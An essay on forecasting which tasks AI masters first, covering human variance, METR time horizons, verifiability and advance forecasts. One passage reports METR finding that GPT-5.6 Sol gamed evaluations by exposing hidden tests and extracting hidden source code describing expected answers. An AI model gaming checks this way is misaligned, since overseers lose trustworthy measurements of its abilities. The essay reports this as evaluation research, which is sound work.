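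Models can now do far more than a second's worth of thinking without writing anything down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a test in which OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had to answer without written reasoning. The model probably succeeds half the time on tasks that take people 15 to 40 minutes, but this estimate is uncertain because most of the test was too easy for the model. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models would pass seven minutes by 2028.

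### How far the best people exceed the median

Erdil proposes looking at how much people differ in their ability at a task. If the best people are far better than the median person after the same amount of training, machines should master the task early. He suggests that mathematicians may differ tenfold in how much research they produce, whereas nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as anyone else's. He argues that natural selection has reduced the differences between people in old and vital skills but has had little effect on newer ones.

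In the table, this rule puts sums, chess, prose and research mathematics before naming objects, driving and laundry. Leaving out the tie between prose and driving, that makes 11 pairs, and eight are right. The three wrong predictions are that prose would come before naming objects, and that research mathematics would come before both naming objects and driving. Erdil also considers the supply of training data, which would explain why naming objects came early, but then a forecaster has to weigh two factors with no stated method for doing so.

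The rule is also hard to apply, because a forecaster can often make a task look high or low in variance by choosing how to measure it. An exchange among Erdil's readers shows the problem. One objected that people differ hugely in movement too, since hardly anyone could become an Olympic gymnast however hard they trained. Another replied that gymnastics isn't an ancient skill, while running is, and that people differ less in running. The best runners finish a marathon in about two hours, and an ordinary thirty-year-old could walk the distance in about nine, which is 4.5 times as long. An ordinary chess player given 4.5 times as long to think would still lose to a champion. That is true, but the comparison measures running by time and chess by wins, which aren't on the same scale.

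### How long the task takes a person

The most carefully measured rule is based on how long a task takes people. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then gives AI systems the same tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. If one person took an hour and another took four, the task counts as two hours (√(1 × 4) = 2). Each AI system normally gets six attempts at each task.

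METR then fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success, p, to the task's length, t. It can be written as

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the length at which the system succeeds half the time. METR calls h the system's 50% time horizon. Suppose h is two hours and b is 1. The system then has a 67% chance on a one-hour task and a 33% chance on a four-hour one, and it reaches 80% only on tasks of half an hour or less. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, and the system itself usually works several times faster than a person.

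Horizons have grown quickly. METR (2026) put the doubling time from 2019 to 2025 at 196 days, which means more than threefold growth each year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of those figures, put the recent rate at about tenfold a year. METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time has fallen to 3.6 months.

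How long a task takes people is still only a loose guide to whether a machine can do it. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for the systems than tasks that take two minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

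Measurements are least certain for the longest tasks. The task set METR used through most of 2026 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the others. It warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that task set. The November update added longer tasks.

The time a person needs for a task is a poor predictor of which tasks machines will master first when the tasks are of different kinds. If a trip takes 20 minutes, a page of prose an hour and a game of chess several hours, ranking the seven tasks by time gets 12 of the 20 pairs right, hardly better than chance. Timing chess by the move instead of the game raises that to 14. Laundry accounts for half of the mistakes in the first ranking, because folding a shirt takes a person a minute and machines still can't do it that fast. METR also expects time horizons to differ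 by several orders of magnitude between different kinds of valuable work.

The kind of task matters even within software companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimated METR horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's work. For the same models, at 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are approximate because Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from general benchmark scores. He discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, but that could hardly account for a gap this size. METR had also already found that the systems it tested did worse on messier tasks, and when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

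### What can be checked

METR's tasks were clean partly because a computer had to mark them. Some researchers think this property, verifiability, is itself the best predictor. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, argued in 2025 that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to check. He lists five conditions that make a task easy to train for:

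- people agree on what a good answer is
- a check takes only seconds
- many checks can run at once
- the check closely tracks how good the answer is
- answers can be ranked, instead of just passing or failing

A sudoku takes a while to solve and moments to check. An essay can take longer to check than to write if the checker has to look up every fact. In Wei's extreme case, anyone can propose a new diet of only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it's good for people would take years.

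Wei also notes that adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do, yet machines mastered sums first. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who co-founded OpenAI, explains this by distinguishing two kinds of software. In a post from November 2025 that MarketNews reprinted, he wrote that traditional software "easily automates what you can specify", whereas neural networks easily automate what you can verify. Work that can be specified is close to what Autor and colleagues meant by routine work in 2003. For work that can be verified, Willison (2025) quotes three requirements. The program must be able to start again after each attempt, make a great many attempts, and get an automatic score for each one.

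By this standard, machines should master sums, chess, naming objects and mathematics before driving, prose and laundry. Ten of those 12 pairs are in the right order, the best result of the four rules. The two errors are placing mathematics before driving and before prose. However, it was easy to class mathematics as checkable after seeing computers check the proofs of 2026. For most of the history of mathematics, people checked proofs by reading them, sometimes for months.

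Prose is the more serious exception, because people don't agree on what good prose is and no program can score it reliably. Machines learned to write by imitating an enormous amount of human text. Karpathy allows for this, but calls imitation a weaker method. With imitation added, the rule becomes that machines can master whatever people can specify, demonstrate often enough or check easily. This rule covers all six tasks that machines have managed, but it would also cover almost anything they might manage next, so it is more useful for explaining successes than for predicting them.

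Easy checking isn't enough either. Narayanan mentions the thousands of problems that computer scientists call NP-complete. One is to decide whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given total. If somebody hands you the right numbers, you can check them in a minute. Finding them may be hopeless, because a list of 60 numbers has about 10¹⁸ possible selections, and nobody knows a method that is quick for every list. Wei's rule avoids this problem by covering only tasks that are "possible to solve", but a forecaster usually doesn't know in advance which tasks those are. Programs also often do well on practical versions of NP-complete problems by settling for a good answer instead of a perfect one, as they did in chess.

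People can also make a task easier to check. Wei's examples are answer keys for mathematics problems and sets of tests for software, and the labels on Li's photographs did the same for vision. Researchers made the long office tasks of OSWorld 2.0 checkable by writing a scoring scheme for each one. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of them in June 2026. Later that year OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 72.6%. The two figures may not count partly finished tasks in the same way, but the rise suggests that machines can improve quickly at open-ended tasks after somebody finds a way to mark them. How verifiable a task is therefore depends partly on where laboratories decide to spend money.

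A check that is easy to run may still be a poor one. The programmer Alperen Keles doubts that two people would ever write exactly the same tests for the same piece of software, so passing the tests means satisfying one person's idea of what the software should do. The technology publisher O'Reilly warns that good verification might turn out to be harder than training the models. AI systems can also exploit flawed checks. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model put code in its trial submissions that revealed one task's hidden tests, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from it than from any public model it had tested in the same way, and the model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

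Li offers a rival test for tasks done entirely on a computer. Under this test, AI can help when the difficulty is missing information, but not when people disagree about what the information means, as the cancer patient's family did. This may well be right about who will be allowed to decide, but it is weaker as a prediction about ability. Li counts persuasion among the human dealings that automation can't handle, yet GPT-4 had already out-argued people in most of the debates that had a winner in Salvi's experiment.

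### Forecasts made before the answer was known

All these scores come from fitting rules to the past. Someone who knows that machines mastered chess before driving can always find a property that chess has and driving lacks. Predictions made in advance are a better test, but there are few of them.

On 27 December 2024 Erdil published a list of work he expected machines to automate relatively early: the abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, software engineering, art that needs no physical skill (such as novels, music and digital pictures), and large parts of senior management. He expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later. He added that working in person doesn't protect a job, since teachers and pharmacists work in person but don't need much dexterity.

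Two years later the list looks good. Machines have solved famous problems in mathematics and can finish a week's worth of programming, and they haven't replaced plumbers. The parts about art and management are harder to judge. Programs were already making pictures in 2022, so the part about art was hardly a prediction, and Erdil expected AI to make managers more productive while people kept the jobs. Language models were also improving fast at mathematics and code by the time he wrote, so someone who extended the trend would have made a similar list without any theory of evolution. The researchers surveyed a year earlier could have done the same, but they expected machines to wire a house ten years before proving a famous theorem, while Erdil correctly put mathematics first.

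Wei predicted in 2025 that within a few years AI would solve every solvable problem that meets all five of his conditions. His example was finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons with sides of length one, a problem that Google's system AlphaEvolve had worked on by proposing answers, scoring them and improving the best. The deadline hasn't passed, and the word "solvable" makes the forecast hard to refute. The forecast doesn't cover the Riemann hypothesis, because a proof is either complete or not, and one of the conditions is that answers can be ranked.

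Time horizons can be used to predict when machines will master tasks, as well as in what order. In August 2025, METR measured GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. Horizons had been doubling every seven months, a pace that would have brought the best models to about ten hours by November 2026. Instead they reached about 40 hours, a working week, which implies doubling every 3.6 months (2.28 hours × 2^(15/3.6) ≈ 41). Horizons kept growing, as the trend predicted, but reached 40 hours more than a year earlier than they would have at the old pace. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, but it hadn't by November 2026.

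Growth in machine abilities may yet level off. Brooks (2017) gives the example of storage in a $400 iPod, which doubled every year from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. Ten more doublings would have given about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017. The iPhone with the most storage that year had 256, because people had stopped wanting more once their whole music collection fitted in a pocket. Growth can also hit a physical limit, or may never have followed a steady law. METR sees no sign of a ceiling in its own data, but points out that a curve that later levels off looks the same early on as one that doesn't.

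### Proofs and research judgement

Narayanan's own expectations can be tested too. He doubted that machines would soon reason better than experts in open-ended fields such as law and science, and he suggested two possible obstacles in AI as Normal Technology. One is that nobody can tell a program quickly and accurately which of a million legal arguments are good, whereas a chess program can play millions of games and learn at once which it won. The other is that a program can't be far better at medicine than the medical knowledge it has to work with.

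The proofs of 2026 are evidence against a general doubt about machine reasoning, since the best mathematicians had failed for generations to solve some of those problems. But you would expect such proofs given his two obstacles, because mathematics has neither. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, and a proof needs no new facts about the world. Automatic checking wasn't always needed for the final result (nine mathematicians verified OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's conjecture), but mathematics gives a program far more to practise on than law does.

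His doubts hold up better for the parts of research that come before the proof, such as deciding what is worth studying. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgement in METR's November update. In one, models designed new ways of testing AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

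These results are also harder to interpret than a score on a mathematics problem, because METR's researchers judged the designs by their own standards and can read only a limited number of them. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. If he is right, forecasters will have the least evidence about the work they disagree about most.

### Making a forecast that can fail

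Forecasters can improve their predictions without a reliable rule. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined five well-known cases, including the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field, and Dreyfus's attack on AI. They found that experts were generally overconfident, that almost everyone should have allowed for more uncertainty, and that explicit models did better than unaided expert judgement. An explicit model, such as the seven-month doubling, can also be wrong, but other people can see which assumption failed.

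Brooks (2017) warns against confusing performance with competence. If a stranger tells you that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, you can assume the stranger also knows roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether a three-month-old baby could play. The programs that labelled photographs in 2017 had no such knowledge. Language models can now answer those questions easily, but the same mistake is still easy to make with harder tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and a person who could do that would probably be a capable research assistant. Yet *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models, including the later GPT-6.2 Astra, tasks from its own daily work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

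It also helps to state the order and the date separately. Suppose the best models can do tasks that take a person a 40-hour week. Tasks that take a 2,000-hour year are 50 times as long, or about 5.6 doublings away. Models would reach them in the summer of 2028 if task length doubles every 3.6 months, and in early 2030 if it doubles every seven months. A forecaster could reasonably be unsure which rate to believe and still be confident that models will manage year-long software projects before machines can plumb a house. If the plumbing comes first, the forecaster will have got the order wrong, whichever doubling time was right.

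The surveys show that a forecast also needs to state how fast and how reliably the machine must work, whether it may use tools such as a calculator, and whether the question is about what a laboratory could do or what somebody has done. Narayanan's argument suggests also drawing some of the tasks at random from a long list of things people do. Otherwise the forecast will cover only the tasks that researchers already find interesting.

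### Preparing instead of predicting

Narayanan thinks we should rely much less on prediction. In his view, people want to foresee breakthroughs because they assume the effects will follow at once, but new technology usually takes decades to spread. Factories took about 40 years to replace steam power with electricity. Waymo's cars were on public roads more than 15 years ago, and there was little reason to doubt that they would work eventually, so governments had plenty of time to plan for the drivers who would lose work. He complains that people are only now reacting, in some places by trying to ban the cars.

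He applies this to robots as well. People who trust Moravec's paradox tend to think manual jobs will be safe for a long time, but a breakthrough could come without warning, as it did in computer vision. A government that had already worked out how to support displaced workers wouldn't need to know whether lawyers or plumbers would be affected first.

Brooks gives similar reasons for expecting slow change. Many cars sold in 2017 will still be on the road in 2040, and he regularly saw decades-old equipment in factories, including computers running Windows 3.0, from 1990. But software can spread much faster than machinery. Freelance writers began losing work within months of ChatGPT's release, although the average loss was small. People had almost no warning of ChatGPT, compared with more than ten years for driverless taxis.

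The stronger objection is that AI may speed up its own development. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its earlier rate (plausibly 1.3 to three times), and guessed that AI itself was responsible for most of the increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. After reading the estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all changed their forecasts to say that AI would probably replace human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They count human researchers as replaced once a company would rather lose all of them than its automated ones. Even the forecaster who expected this soonest had previously given even odds of it happening before 2029.

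Forecasts of this kind have often been wrong, and these depend on research judgement, a skill at which METR's own tests found models weak. Naam's comparison with the companies' internal data also points to slower progress. But a government can see a difficulty with Narayanan's plan without believing the forecast date. He recommends adapting to technology that has already appeared, which works if there are years between the first demonstration and the large effects. The length of that gap also has to be predicted, and Lifland and colleagues' forecast would leave about a year.
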